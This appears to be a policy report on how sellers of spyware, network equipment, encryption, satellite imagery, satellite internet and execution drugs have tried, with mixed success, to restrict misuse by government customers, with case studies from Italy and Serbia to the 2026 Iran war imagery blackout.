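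It is unclear whether ICE still has Graphite. In May 2026 the Department of Homeland Security said that ICE had no current relationship with Paragon, according to *DHS Says ICE Has No Relationship With Spyware Maker Paragon Solutions* (2026), an AI-written news page from Political Bytes. Two months later Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2026), was still asking ICE for the contract and for the number of Americans it had targeted. His staff had first asked for a briefing in December 2025. Without the contract, they cannot tell whether it bans targeting journalists and activists, as Italy's did.

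### Cellebrite in Serbia

Cellebrite, also Israeli, sells equipment that police connect to a seized phone to unlock it and copy its contents. In December 2024 Amnesty International's *Serbia* reported that Serbian police and intelligence had used such tools, along with spyware, against journalists and environmental activists. After investigating, Cellebrite announced on 25 February 2025 that it had stopped the customers concerned from using its products, at least for the time being. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) then called for a halt to all exports of surveillance and forensic technology to Serbia until the country had independent oversight.

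Amnesty's first report, published in December, did not deter the police. On 25 December they held a student activist after he tried to attend a ruling-party rally. Someone used Cellebrite's tool on his phone, according to SHARE Foundation's *Cellebrite halts use of its forensic tool in Serbia* (2025). Amnesty published his case three days after the cut-off.

The effect of a cut-off like this depends on the equipment. Pegasus runs partly through NSO's own infrastructure, so NSO can disconnect a customer. A phone-unlocking kit can work offline in a police station, and its maker may have no way to disable it remotely. The maker can still withhold licence renewals and updates, but a customer with ten months left on its licence might be able to use the kit until then. After that, or sooner if phone makers fix the flaws the kit relies on, it will fail on more and more phones. Older phones stay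 exposed for longest, and the police keep whatever they have already copied.

Cellebrite had already announced that it would stop selling in China and Hong Kong in 2020, and in Russia and Belarus in 2021, after campaigners publicised police use of its tools there. But when Citizen Lab reported in early 2026 that it had found traces of Cellebrite's tools on phones taken from activists in Jordan and from a Kenyan opposition politician, the company announced no suspension at the time.

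### Sandvine's price for getting off the blacklist

In 2020 the Canadian company Sandvine gave up a contract in Belarus after press reports that the government had used Sandvine's equipment to block websites during protests. The equipment sits inside a network and sorts its traffic. An internet provider can use it to keep video calls smooth, and a government can use it to block news sites or to redirect a chosen person's browser to a page that installs spyware. Citizen Lab had reported abuses of the equipment in Turkey and Egypt as early as 2018.

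Sandvine retreated much further after the US government stepped in. In February 2024 the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, because customers had used its products to monitor and censor the web on a mass scale and to target dissidents. A listed company cannot receive American goods or technology without a special licence, which officials would probably have refused, according to CNBC Africa's *US removes Sandvine from trade restriction list after corporate reforms*.

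Sandvine hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to identify reforms and argue its case to officials (Paul, Weiss, *Sandvine Removed from Commerce Department's Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms*). Sandvine changed its leadership, created a business ethics committee and promised to spend profits on protecting rights. By October it had left 32 non-democratic countries and was leaving 24 more. The Commerce Department then removed it from the Entity List (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms*, 2024).

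Sandvine (2024) announced that it would sell only in democratic countries. In the countries it was leaving, this in effect replaced a rule about how customers could use its equipment with a rule about who could buy it. The new rule is far easier to apply, because the seller needs to know only what kind of government it is dealing with. But it would not have stopped the Italian surveillance, and it deprives harmless customers in authoritarian countries of ordinary network equipment. Sandvine still has to watch for misuse in the countries where it stays, and it promised the Commerce Department that it would.

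The blacklist worked on Sandvine because the company needed American technology and could still sell to customers in democracies. NSO faced the same kind of penalty and spent heavily on lobbying. Access Now's *Proceed with caution* (2024) welcomed Sandvine's reforms but warned against removing companies from the list before anyone knew whether the changes would last. Once a company is off the list, the US government's main leverage over it is the threat of putting it back.

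### Who noticed first

| Customer cut off | Who exposed the misuse | When the company acted |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia (Hacking Team) | Citizen Lab, February 2014 | Late 2014 |
| Sudan (Hacking Team) | Citizen Lab, by February 2014 | November 2014, in secret |
| Italy (Paragon) | WhatsApp, January 2025 | February 2025 |
| Serbia (Cellebrite) | Amnesty International, December 2024 | February 2025 |
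| 56 countries (Sandvine) | Citizen Lab and journalists, in the best-known cases | After the US blacklisting of February 2024 |

In every case where the discoverer is known, outsiders exposed the misuse and the company acted only afterwards. Microsoft's action against an Israeli military unit in 2025 also followed press reports. Publicity did not always produce a quick response. Hacking Team took most of a year to act in the Ethiopian case, and Sandvine made its widest withdrawal only when it faced a government penalty.

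Outside investigators have evidence that the sellers lack. Amnesty and Citizen Lab can examine victims' phones, and WhatsApp can see attacks that pass through its service. Citizen Lab's work on Paragon began with a tip about a single piece of infrastructure, which Marczak used to develop a way to recognise the company's systems around the world. But outsiders still miss some evidence. Citizen Lab found forensic traces of Graphite on Casarini's and Caccia's phones well before anyone could confirm the attack on Cancellato, and in the meantime the committee treated the lack of traces on his phone as a reason for doubt.

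The sample is biased because cut-offs usually become public only when the misuse does. A company that discovered the misuse itself and quietly ended the contract would not appear in the table. When Paragon announced its break with Italy, The Record wrote that no spyware maker had publicly acknowledged ending a government contract over abuse before. But one company, NSO, claims to have cut off six customers in two years, so there have probably been many secret terminations.

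The Hacking Team leak is the best evidence of what secret cases look like, because it revealed how a company behaved when it expected nobody to be watching. Hacking Team suspended Ethiopia and Sudan after outsiders had complained. This evidence comes from one company and is more than ten years old, but the design of the products supports it, since a seller that cannot see its customers' targets, as Paragon says it cannot, will rarely be the first to find a breach. Secret cases are more likely to differ from public ones in timing, because a company may well act on a private complaint before any journalist hears of it.

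COPASIR complained that messaging companies' warnings can expose lawful intelligence operations. It asked the Italian parliament and government to consider rules that would let an official body check whether surveillance was legitimate before a company warned the target. Under such rules, an Italian authority could have reviewed WhatsApp's January 2025 warnings to Casarini and Caccia before they went out. It might have stopped them, since the committee found the surveillance of the two men lawful.

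## Why did encryption companies have so little control over state buyers?

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Once a government has installed a copy, the software runs on the government's own computers and doesn't need to contact its maker. The maker can't see what the government encrypts. Unlike NSO and satellite companies, which can cut a customer off, it usually has no way to stop the software or take the copy back. An AI developer loses control in the same way once it hands over a model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

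Hacking Team relied on the threat of withholding updates, but that threat is weaker for encryption companies because a sound cipher can stay secure for decades. The best ciphers are also public, so a government that loses one supplier can find another or hire programmers to write its own version. A seller could make its product check in with the company and stop working if the company objects, but few governments would trust their secrets to a product a foreign firm could switch off.

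The seller's best chance to impose a limit is therefore at the time of sale, but states imposed most of the limits at that stage.

### What American export rules made sellers check

American companies can export most encryption under License Exception ENC, a standing permission to export without an individual licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the exception and last amended its text, *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, in April 2024. For ordinary products, the exception applies equally to government and private buyers, though other rules can still block a sale, for instance to a sanctioned army.

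The distinction matters for more sensitive products. The table gives a simplified version of the rules. It omits buyers in a list of favoured countries and in the few countries, such as Cuba and Iran, that the exception excludes entirely. It is based on the regulation and on BIS's *When a license is required*.

| Product | Private buyer | "Less sensitive" agency | "More sensitive" agency |
|---|---|---|---|
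| Ordinary encryption | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| High-capacity network equipment | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Unpublished source code, or products customised for governments | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Codebreaking tools | No licence | Licence | Licence |

Governments in the favoured countries escape most of this, but even they need a licence for codebreaking tools.

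BIS's *Government end users* lists postal services, census offices, national museums and local police among the less sensitive agencies. The more sensitive ones include armies, intelligence agencies, national police and prisons, but also legislatures, foreign ministries and central banks. The list makes more sense as a guide to whose messages American intelligence would most like to read than as an attempt only to prevent repression, because it treats foreign ministries more strictly than local police. An official at Fort Meade, where the National Security Agency (NSA) has its headquarters, reviews the companies' classification requests.

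When a sale needs a licence, BIS considers whether the recipient government could use the product to violate human rights, even if the licence is required for some other reason.

Suppose an American company wants to sell equipment that encrypts a gigabit of traffic per second, four times the threshold for high-capacity equipment, in a country that is not on the favoured list. It must send BIS the technical details and wait 30 days. Whether it then needs a licence depends on the customer. It needs one to sell to the interior ministry, but not to the postal service. It can also sell to the national phone company without a licence, apparently even if the state owns the phone company, because BIS does not count telecommunications companies as government end users. This is a large gap, since a government can do much of its surveillance and censorship through the phone company's network.

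Twice a year the company must report the name and address of each direct buyer of such equipment, and how much each one bought. If it sells through a reseller, it must name the final customer only if it collected the name. BIS exempts free and anonymous downloads from this reporting. Resellers may not pass the sensitive products on to a government agency in the same country unless a licence or another exception allows it.

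Companies learned from this screening who their customers were, but very little about what those customers did next. The exception's closest thing to an end-use restriction covers codebreaking tools and software for penetrating or probing networks. A company cannot use the exception to export these if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use them to get into a system without the owner's permission. This clause considers only what the company knows at the time of export, so it does not require the company to monitor use afterwards.

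The rules have also loosened. In October 2000 the US government stopped distinguishing between government and private buyers in the EU and eight other countries (Federal Register, 2000). Government agencies outside those countries still needed licences for the sensitive products until September 2016. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then extended the licence exception to less sensitive agencies, which is why the postal service in the example needs no licence.

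### A software licence for human rights

The clearest attempt by software authors to bind governments came in November 2002 from Hacktivismo, a group connected with the hacker collective Cult of the Dead Cow. It wrote programs to help people get around censorship and released them under the Hacktivismo Enhanced-Source Software License Agreement, or HESSLA. Anyone could read, change and share the code, but anyone who used a program, including a government, thereby accepted a list of forbidden uses.

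The list of banned uses in version 0.1 of Hacktivismo's draft was much broader than NSO's. It banned using the software to violate human rights, to gather evidence for such a violation, to censor published information, or for "any surveillance, espionage, or monitoring of individuals". It made no exception for wiretaps approved by a judge. Another clause barred any government body with a policy or practice, official or not, of violating anyone's human rights. Read literally, that clause barred a police force with a record of beating suspects from using the software even to protect its payroll. The draft also prohibited anyone who changed the code from adding a back door or weakening the encryption.

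Hacktivismo also tried to deal with sovereign immunity in advance. Under its licence, a government that used the software gave up its immunity from lawsuits and from the seizure of its property. If its lawyers thought some legal doctrine made the licence unenforceable, the government had to tell the author in writing before using the program, then wait until both sides had signed an agreement that it conceded was enforceable. A government that did not give this notice lost the right to raise the doctrine later. Nor could a government exempt itself by passing a law.

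Hacktivismo's licence allowed victims, as well as the software's author, to sue. Victims could ask for punitive damages, and they were not limited to the courts of the government they were suing. They could bring cases against the United States in Ottawa, London or Paris, and against other governments in Washington. In its press release, Hacktivismo suggested that the licence might be the victims' "long-needed ticket into court" and named Myanmar and China as governments that should avoid its software.

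Nobody appears to have enforced the HESSLA against a government. There is no known lawsuit or settlement under it, so no court has had to decide whether a state can give up its immunity by downloading a program. Critics at the time called the licence a publicity tool. According to eWeek's *Hackers Fight Censorship, Human Rights Violations*, a member of the group called this criticism "a cheap shot" but admitted that the licence would bring some short-lived notoriety.

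Even a government that had clearly consented would have been hard to catch breaking the licence. In a footnote about ordinary open-source licences, Hacktivismo imagined American police secretly copying code from a free program into classified surveillance software. If the police kept their source code secret, outsiders could not compare the two programs and would have only the government's word that it had copied nothing. The HESSLA gave authors more rights against such a government but no new way to find out what it was doing.

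### The free-software objection

The free software movement shares Hacktivismo's distrust of secret code, but it rejected the group's licence, the HESSLA. The GNU Project, the movement's best-known software effort, agreed that the acts the HESSLA forbade were "inexcusable", but held that a licence restricting what people do with a program is not a free software licence. The people most likely to sympathise with Hacktivismo's goals therefore could not work on its software without breaking their own principles.

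Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, makes a partly practical argument against licences that restrict how software is used in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*. He points out that a software author enforces a licence through the state, so a state that wants to torture people will ignore a ban on torture. American courts have dismissed suits by victims of US torture on grounds of national secrecy, and he expects that they would dismiss a programmer's suit too.

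Hacktivismo partly foresaw this, so it sent cases against the United States to foreign courts. Stallman does not discuss this provision, which would have helped only if a foreign court had accepted the waiver and the victims had then found American government property to seize. Both seem unlikely.

Stallman also worries about what would happen if restrictions did work. An operating system contains hundreds of components by different authors. If one author banned military use, another banned animal experiments and a third banned commercial use, users would have to check every component before every task. He expects most would give up and buy proprietary software. This problem is serious for software that strangers assemble from shared parts, but much smaller for a company such as NSO, which sells a finished product under a single contract.

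Stallman's last objection is moral: the maker of a pen should not control what people write with it, even though an official may use it to order torture, and he thinks the same of a text editor or a compiler. The comparison is persuasive for general tools in private hands. It is less persuasive for a state agency that abuses people, because the freedom at stake is mostly the victims', and it hardly fits a product built for surveillance. Stallman accepts something close to this last point when he writes that developers can decide what their programs are good for by choosing which features to build.

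### Crypto AG's secret owners

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments, which used them to protect messages between their embassies, armies and spies. Some customers got secure machines, while others, without knowing it, got machines with weaknesses that let the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service read their messages. The two agencies had secretly bought the company in 1970, and American codebreakers helped design its machines. The Germans sold their share in the 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. Greg Miller of the Washington Post, working with the German broadcaster ZDF, revealed the secret purchase in February 2020, drawing on a classified CIA history.

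Crypto AG didn't forbid its customers anything. Its contracts could have promised complete confidentiality, and most of its staff would have believed them. The limit was a weakness in the mathematics of its encryption, which a government without first-rate codebreakers was unlikely to find. The weakness let the owners see what customers were doing, which other encryption sellers can't do, and they used it to spy on those customers rather than to prevent abuses.

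Some customers did become suspicious. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who knew nothing of the arrangement, and held him for nine months. After his release he began to talk about his suspicions, and several governments suspended their contracts. Iran soon resumed buying the machines, according to the CIA history. Customers sometimes keep buying from a supplier they distrust, especially when they have few good alternatives.

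The Crypto AG case still creates a problem for honest sellers. A company might keep some influence over a product after delivery for a decent reason, such as stopping a customer that commits atrocities, but the customer cannot easily tell that kind of influence from Crypto AG's. A published policy does not remove this doubt, because Crypto AG also looked like a respectable business in a neutral country. Stallman recommends free software to armies because they can inspect it for back doors. The US Department of War has stated a similar fear, that Anthropic might alter Claude during an operation.

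A seller that wants both influence and trust probably has to disclose exactly what it can do to a delivered product and let the customer check this. Disclosure works badly for a secret safeguard, because a hostile customer that knew where to look could remove it.

### Apple and the keys it does not hold

Sellers can also limit a government openly, by designing a product so that they cannot read users' data themselves. Apple's Advanced Data Protection is an optional setting for iCloud, the company's online storage and backup service. When it is on, users' devices create and store the encryption keys and Apple has no copy, so it cannot hand over readable content even when a court orders it to.

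Apple's dispute with Britain over this feature is about the government's demand for access to other people's data. Apple was not trying to restrict what British officials did with iPhones they had bought.

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. The government gave Apple one in January 2025, and Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection in Britain instead of building a way in, according to EFF (2025), an American digital rights group. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, a later court filing indicated that the order covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world. The filing rested on "assumed facts", which the government had not confirmed.

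Apple challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance. The government wanted even the existence of the case kept secret, but in April 2025 the tribunal refused and named both parties. That August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. By October the Financial Times was reporting that Britain had issued a new order in September, this one limited to British users.

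The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). Under the notice, Apple had needed British permission to discuss the matter with the US government, according to a letter from two members of Congress quoted in the ruling. Britain let the company brief the vice president and the attorney general, but not Congress.

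On 19 November 2026 the judges confirmed publicly that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". They thought anyone with "even a passing interest" already knew this (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). They have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. A full hearing is due in the first half of 2027 (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

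The government argues that a judge can already authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that online storage should be no different. In a statement to Martin's outlet, The Record, it said such decisions belong with elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". This argument from elections is stronger here than in most disputes between sellers and states, because Parliament passed the law and a tribunal can review the order. The main reply is that if Apple keeps a way into everyone's backups, a hacker or a less scrupulous government may also be able to use it.

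So far, Apple is not known to have built a way into backups that Advanced Data Protection already covered, and users outside Britain still have the feature. But holding no keys protects a company only from demands for content, and a government can still order it to change the product. British users lost their protection because Apple could not both obey the order and keep offering the feature.

The design also would not help a seller restrict a government customer. If an official stored the files of an illegal surveillance operation in an iCloud account with Advanced Data Protection on, Apple could not read them.

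## What can a satellite company refuse a government?

A satellite company has most of the control that an encryption seller lacks, because it sells a continuing supply of pictures. Planet Labs, which has more than 200 satellites, can stop the supply at any time, and a general who wants to know where an enemy's tanks are today gets little from last month's image.

A satellite company can also refuse without ending a contract. It can suspend one user's account, withhold pictures of a particular area from everybody, or delay the release of new pictures. Shakil (2026) reported in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* that Vantor, formerly Maxar, can limit who orders new pictures of a sensitive region and who buys old ones. None of these measures affects pictures the customer has already downloaded.

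Customers have to tell the seller where to point the satellite, so the seller also knows more about their targets than Paragon knows about its own customers' targets. But the seller can't tell from an order for sharp pictures of an apartment block whether the customer plans to bomb the building or count the people who need shelter.

### What the terms forbid

In *Ethics*, Planet Labs promises that a breach of its rule on targeting civilians "will result in suspension or termination", whereas NSO weakened a similar promise to "can result in". But Planet judges breaches itself, and only after a "complete review of all available sources of information". It sets no deadline for the review, so a war could easily end before it is finished, and it doesn't promise to publish the result.

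Planet also screens customers before a sale, asking how they plan to use the images and who will handle them. It tries to ensure that military and intelligence customers answer to an internationally recognised government that has signed treaties such as the Geneva Conventions. This test excludes very few states, since nearly all have joined the Geneva Conventions. Planet is stricter about coal, refusing to support any use whose main purpose is to extract more of it. Such a purpose is probably easier to detect than a plan to attack civilians.

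There is no public evidence that Planet's clause on civilians has ever restrained a government, or that any state has lost access under it. NSO says it has ended a contract quietly, and Planet may have done the same.

Customer licences mostly govern who may receive and copy the pictures. NASA's *CSDA Program EULA for Planet Data* (2021) covers American civil agencies but not the military or intelligence agencies. Civil agencies may make unlimited copies and share them with each other and their contractors. They may not post the pictures publicly, and they must make "reasonable efforts" to keep them from commercial users. The licence doesn't forbid any purpose. If Planet is worried about "improper use", it and the agency are supposed to "collaborate and coordinate". The agency's rights to the pictures are perpetual and irrevocable, and federal regulations override the licence where they conflict.

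Planet might still be able to stop sending new pictures under the wider contract. It may also have thought a licence for scientists didn't need a ban on targeting civilians. Its military contracts could be stricter, though armed forces have more reason and more power than scientists to resist such terms.

A 2021 version of Maxar's *End User License Terms* gives the company much stronger remedies, but mainly to protect its sales. A customer may use the pictures only for internal purposes and may not resell them or use them to do work for others. Maxar can audit the customer once a year with 30 days' notice and charge any unpaid fees it finds. If Maxar ends the licence, the customer must delete every copy and certify the deletion within ten days. Paragon wanted this kind of check in Italy but could not get one.

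Two of Maxar's clauses restrict what its satellite pictures can be used for. The first forbids uses that violate applicable law, which is close to an "all lawful uses" term. The second forbids customers from knowingly dealing with groups that would probably use the pictures to break the law or to harm the interests of Maxar or the US government, the only government whose interests the licence names. An army that used the pictures to shell a town might break the first clause, if someone could show that the attack was unlawful.

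Maxar also disclaims liability when "acts, directives and orders of government" prevent it from delivering. A customer that loses its images because of a U.S. government order would therefore have little chance of recovering damages.

### Three ways for Washington to close the shutter

Since 1992 every American commercial satellite operator has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The licence lets the government order the company to withhold pictures for national security reasons, a power called shutter control. Such an order is hard to challenge as a violation of press freedom because it goes to a satellite company and not to a news publisher, according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026).

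The government has never formally used this power. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in fine detail. Because this was a purchase, there was no government order for a newspaper to contest. Buying exclusive access would be much harder today because companies in several countries sell such pictures.

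A 2020 rule change narrowed shutter control. Restrictions must now apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". In the new rules, the government also recognises that foreign satellites can supply much of the same data.

The government can avoid these limits by asking a company to withhold pictures voluntarily. A request costs nothing, and the company has no order to appeal. The company can refuse, but the US government is these companies' largest customer, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). American defence and intelligence work brings in as much as 59% of revenue for some operators, according to Рудич's *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (2026), a Russian-language account of a New York Times investigation.

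### ImageSat and Venezuela

A 2007 lawsuit suggests how a home government might steer a satellite company without a public order. ImageSat, an Israeli company, rented time on its satellites to governments that had no satellites of their own. A customer could buy exclusive rights to everything a satellite photographed within about 2,500 kilometres of the customer's ground station. Israel Aerospace Industries, a state-run defence manufacturer, owned 42% of ImageSat.

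Minority investors in ImageSat sued in New York, alleging that the Israeli defence ministry and the company's large shareholders had blocked profitable deals with Venezuela. Israel originally set few limits, according to The New York Sun's *Spy Satellite Lands Israel in U.S. Court*. ImageSat could not sell to countries within 1,550 miles of Israel, or to Cuba, Iran or North Korea. In 1998 the ministry licensed sales to 60 countries, including Venezuela. According to the suit, the ministry even refused an American request to suspend ImageSat's business with India after India tested a nuclear weapon. The investors said this independence ended after 2000, as relations between the United States and Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, worsened.

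They alleged a commercial motive as well as a diplomatic one. When Venezuela's air force asked for $77 million to buy ImageSat's services, Israel Aerospace Industries supposedly got the amount cut to $6 million to leave more of the budget for its own projects. SpaceNews' *Lawsuit Blames Government-Industry Collusion for Slew of Potential Sales* also describes Chávez's last attempt, an offer to buy up to 30% of ImageSat. The company turned him down in November 2006, three months after Israel joined an American arms embargo on Venezuela.

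SpaceNews reported that the investors put their losses at $210 million or more, while The New York Sun reported a claim of over $6 billion. The two big defence companies they sued called the allegations baseless. Katz reported in *Talansky suit against Israeli satellite firm dismissed in NY* that the New York court dismissed the case because it was the wrong place to hear it. The court therefore never ruled on whether Israel had applied the pressure.

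One of the defendants told SpaceNews anonymously that the investors were wrong on many points but right to ask whether ImageSat was an independent company or an arm of Israel's defence establishment. ImageSat's customers had reason to ask the same question, since by the investors' account Venezuela lost its deal partly because of a conflict between other governments, not because it had misused anything.

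### Ukraine loses access for five days

In March 2025 the Trump administration stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, a move widely seen as pressure to negotiate with Russia. On 7 March Maxar confirmed that Ukrainian users had also lost access to its images through Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery, a US government programme that provides commercial satellite imagery. According to DW's *Ukraine updates* (2025), Maxar said the US government had decided to suspend the accounts, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery for the American military and spies, confirmed this.

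In its defence, Maxar said that each customer decides how to use and share its data, and that nothing had changed in its other programmes, Arab News reported. The distinction is fair, because Ukraine was using a subscription the United States had paid for, and any contracts Ukraine held directly with Maxar could continue. But a state that depends on an ally's subscription has no contract of its own to enforce.

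Zadorozhnyy reports in *Maxar reportedly restores Ukraine's access to high-resolution satellite imagery* that users had access again by 12 March, the day after American and Ukrainian officials met in Jeddah and Washington agreed to resume its support. The suspension had little to do with how Ukraine was using the images, and it ended when the two governments reached a political agreement.

### The Iran war blackout

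A year later the US government's wishes also affected customers who had paid for their own pictures. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within days, journalists had used satellite images, many of them Planet's, to show damage at American bases before the Pentagon had described it. They also found that an American strike had probably hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab, where about 175 people died. Planet then restricted its pictures in steps:

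| Date in 2026 | What Planet did |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Delayed new pictures of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by 96 hours |
| 9 or 11 March | Extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| 4 April | Withheld pictures indefinitely, going back to about 9 March, with exceptions case by case |
| Early July | Restored access to about 250,000 pictures taken since 9 March |
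| November | Had still only partly restored access to the Middle East |

CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) dates Planet's note to customers about the 14-day delay to 9 March, while CJR gives 11 March for the delay.

Planet presented the 14-day delay as its own decision, made after talking to experts inside and outside government. It wanted to keep adversaries from using its images to attack allied troops and civilians. In April it told customers that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold". Planet expected to withhold images until the conflict ended, except those that were urgently needed or in the public interest, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026).

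Vantor had also restricted parts of the region, but it told Reuters that the US government had not contacted it. That is hard to reconcile with Planet's statement that the request went to every provider. Vantor may already have been doing what officials wanted under its own policy. The company has long reserved the right to tighten access in areas where American and allied forces are operating.

The indefinite hold lasted about three months before Planet made most of a large archive available again. Кенер (2026), in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*, reported that the restored pictures showed damage to almost 800 Iranian military sites. But according to Militarnyi, restrictions in the region continued for much of the year and extended to Gaza and southern Lebanon, so the blackout has no clear end date.

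Some delay had a serious military reason, since a recent picture can show an enemy where troops and aircraft are. An Iranian drone had killed six American service members in Kuwait at the start of the war. But the danger from a picture fades quickly. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem" and guessed that embarrassment explained the rest of the delay. Officials did not answer CJR's questions, so his guess is hard to check.

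Withholding the pictures probably did little to limit what Iran could see. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used pictures from an American company. Iran had its own satellite, and in May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying it with images. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the places American companies had stopped covering.

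Journalists could also find substitutes, but these were slower or less detailed. Some bought images from the European company Airbus, and others used free, lower-resolution ones from European science satellites. The Washington Post started with images Iran had published, checked them against images from other satellites, and found damage to 217 structures at 15 American military sites. A researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat told GIJN that even a two-week delay makes it harder to establish facts as events develop (*Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War*, 2026). The restrictions also make it harder to identify what kind of building a strike destroyed and with which weapon, according to Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026).

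The blackout is hard to reconcile with Planet's principles. The company promises to "default to yes" when people ask for its data, except where the law or its own ethics require otherwise. The request for the blackout was voluntary, so the legal exception doesn't apply. Planet could argue that protecting people from attack was an ethical reason, but that argument is much stronger for a short delay than for a hold with no end date.

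### SpaceX sets its own limits in Ukraine

Ukraine's army has depended on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Unlike Planet, SpaceX is publicly known to have limited what a state's army did with its service. In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones. She said SpaceX had never meant the service to become a weapon.

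What happened near Crimea in 2022 is disputed. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally described Musk, who runs SpaceX, ordering engineers to switch off coverage near the coast during a Ukrainian attack with sea drones. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused a request to activate it. Isaacson then accepted that version. On either account, a private executive's decision affected a military operation, but refusing to extend a service is different from cutting it off during an attack. Musk also said that American sanctions on Crimea prevented SpaceX from providing coverage there without the US government's approval, which would make the government partly responsible for the refusal.

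Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered a cut in coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the Kherson region in autumn 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Earlier in 2025, Reuters had reported, citing unnamed sources, that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink if Ukraine did not agree to a deal over its minerals. Musk said this was false.

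Being able to cut off a region or a terminal also doesn't guarantee that a company can stop an enemy from using its service. By November 2026, Iran had used Starlink to direct troops and attack drones against the United States after American forces disrupted its normal communications, according to a Washington Post source cited by Militarnyi. SpaceX had good reason to stop this, but it first had to know which terminals Iran's forces were using.

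### Whose switch is it?

If Planet can cut off an army that bombs civilians, it can also cut off a newspaper, an aid agency or a foreign ministry when its own government asks. A home government will often find this power easier to use than the company will. Planet has to establish what a customer intended before it can enforce its rule on civilians, but it needed to know only which area and date were covered to comply with Washington's request.

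A home government can also control a company through export licences, without being able to switch off its product, but a licence mostly controls what happens before delivery. According to the ImageSat investors, Israel stopped sales to Taiwan by withdrawing the company's export licence to avoid angering China. Germany could not recall Heckler & Koch's rifles from Mexico, and Washington could not have made ordinary encryption software stop working in a foreign ministry. When the product is a continuing service, the home government can reverse its decision long after the sale.

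The Ukrainian case is weaker evidence than it first seems, because the US government was the customer and could have withdrawn the access it had given Ukrainian users even if Maxar had been a foreign company. The Iran blackout is stronger evidence, since many of the people who lost access to images were Planet's own customers. But Planet was agreeing to a request rather than obeying an order. If it had refused, officials might have had to use shutter control openly for the first time and justify the area and duration of the restriction under the 2020 rules. Refusing could therefore have been useful even if Planet had eventually lost, but it would have been risky for a company whose defence and intelligence business had grown by more than 50% in the previous year.

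The US government may soon have more influence over the satellite companies that work for it. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate these companies.

Foreign governments have noticed the danger, and some want systems they control themselves. "People want sovereign space capabilities," Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, said in June, according to Altagrove (2026). Planet Labs (2026) reported record revenue for the three months to July and said it had handed over a satellite to the Swedish armed forces. Germany has bought exclusive rights to direct satellites, with the data platform hosted in Europe, according to Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026). Bill Greer, a former Maxar manager, has co-founded a nonprofit, Common Space, that hopes to operate a satellite for journalists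 and aid workers outside American control.

These arrangements may protect customers from the US government, but they can also weaken the seller's own limits. If Sweden alone controls its satellite, Planet can't easily stop the satellite from taking pictures, even if the US government or Planet's ethics staff asks it to. The Pentagon also fears remote control when it buys AI from an American company, although no foreign government is behind that seller.

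## Did drug makers keep their products out of executions?

From 2011, more than 20 drug makers tried to keep their products out of American execution chambers, and the states resisted with new laws, secret purchases and arguments in court. A drug maker can't disable a sedative it has already shipped, the way Planet can stop supplying pictures, so it has to keep the drug from reaching the wrong customer. Nobody knows how many journalists NSO's customers have hacked, but the date, place and method of every American execution are on the public record. That makes the drug makers' effort the best-documented test of whether sellers can limit what governments do.

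### Hospira gives up thiopental

In 2010 most states that carried out executions injected three drugs in turn: an anaesthetic, a drug to paralyse the prisoner and a drug to stop the heart. Of the 35 states with lethal injection, 34 used the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, and Hospira was its only American maker, according to Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011). Fierce Pharma's *Thiopental shortage to linger with Hospira's exit* reported that Hospira had planned to make the drug in Italy but could not guarantee that none would be used in executions, and feared that the Italian authorities would hold it liable. Hospira gave up the drug in January 2011.

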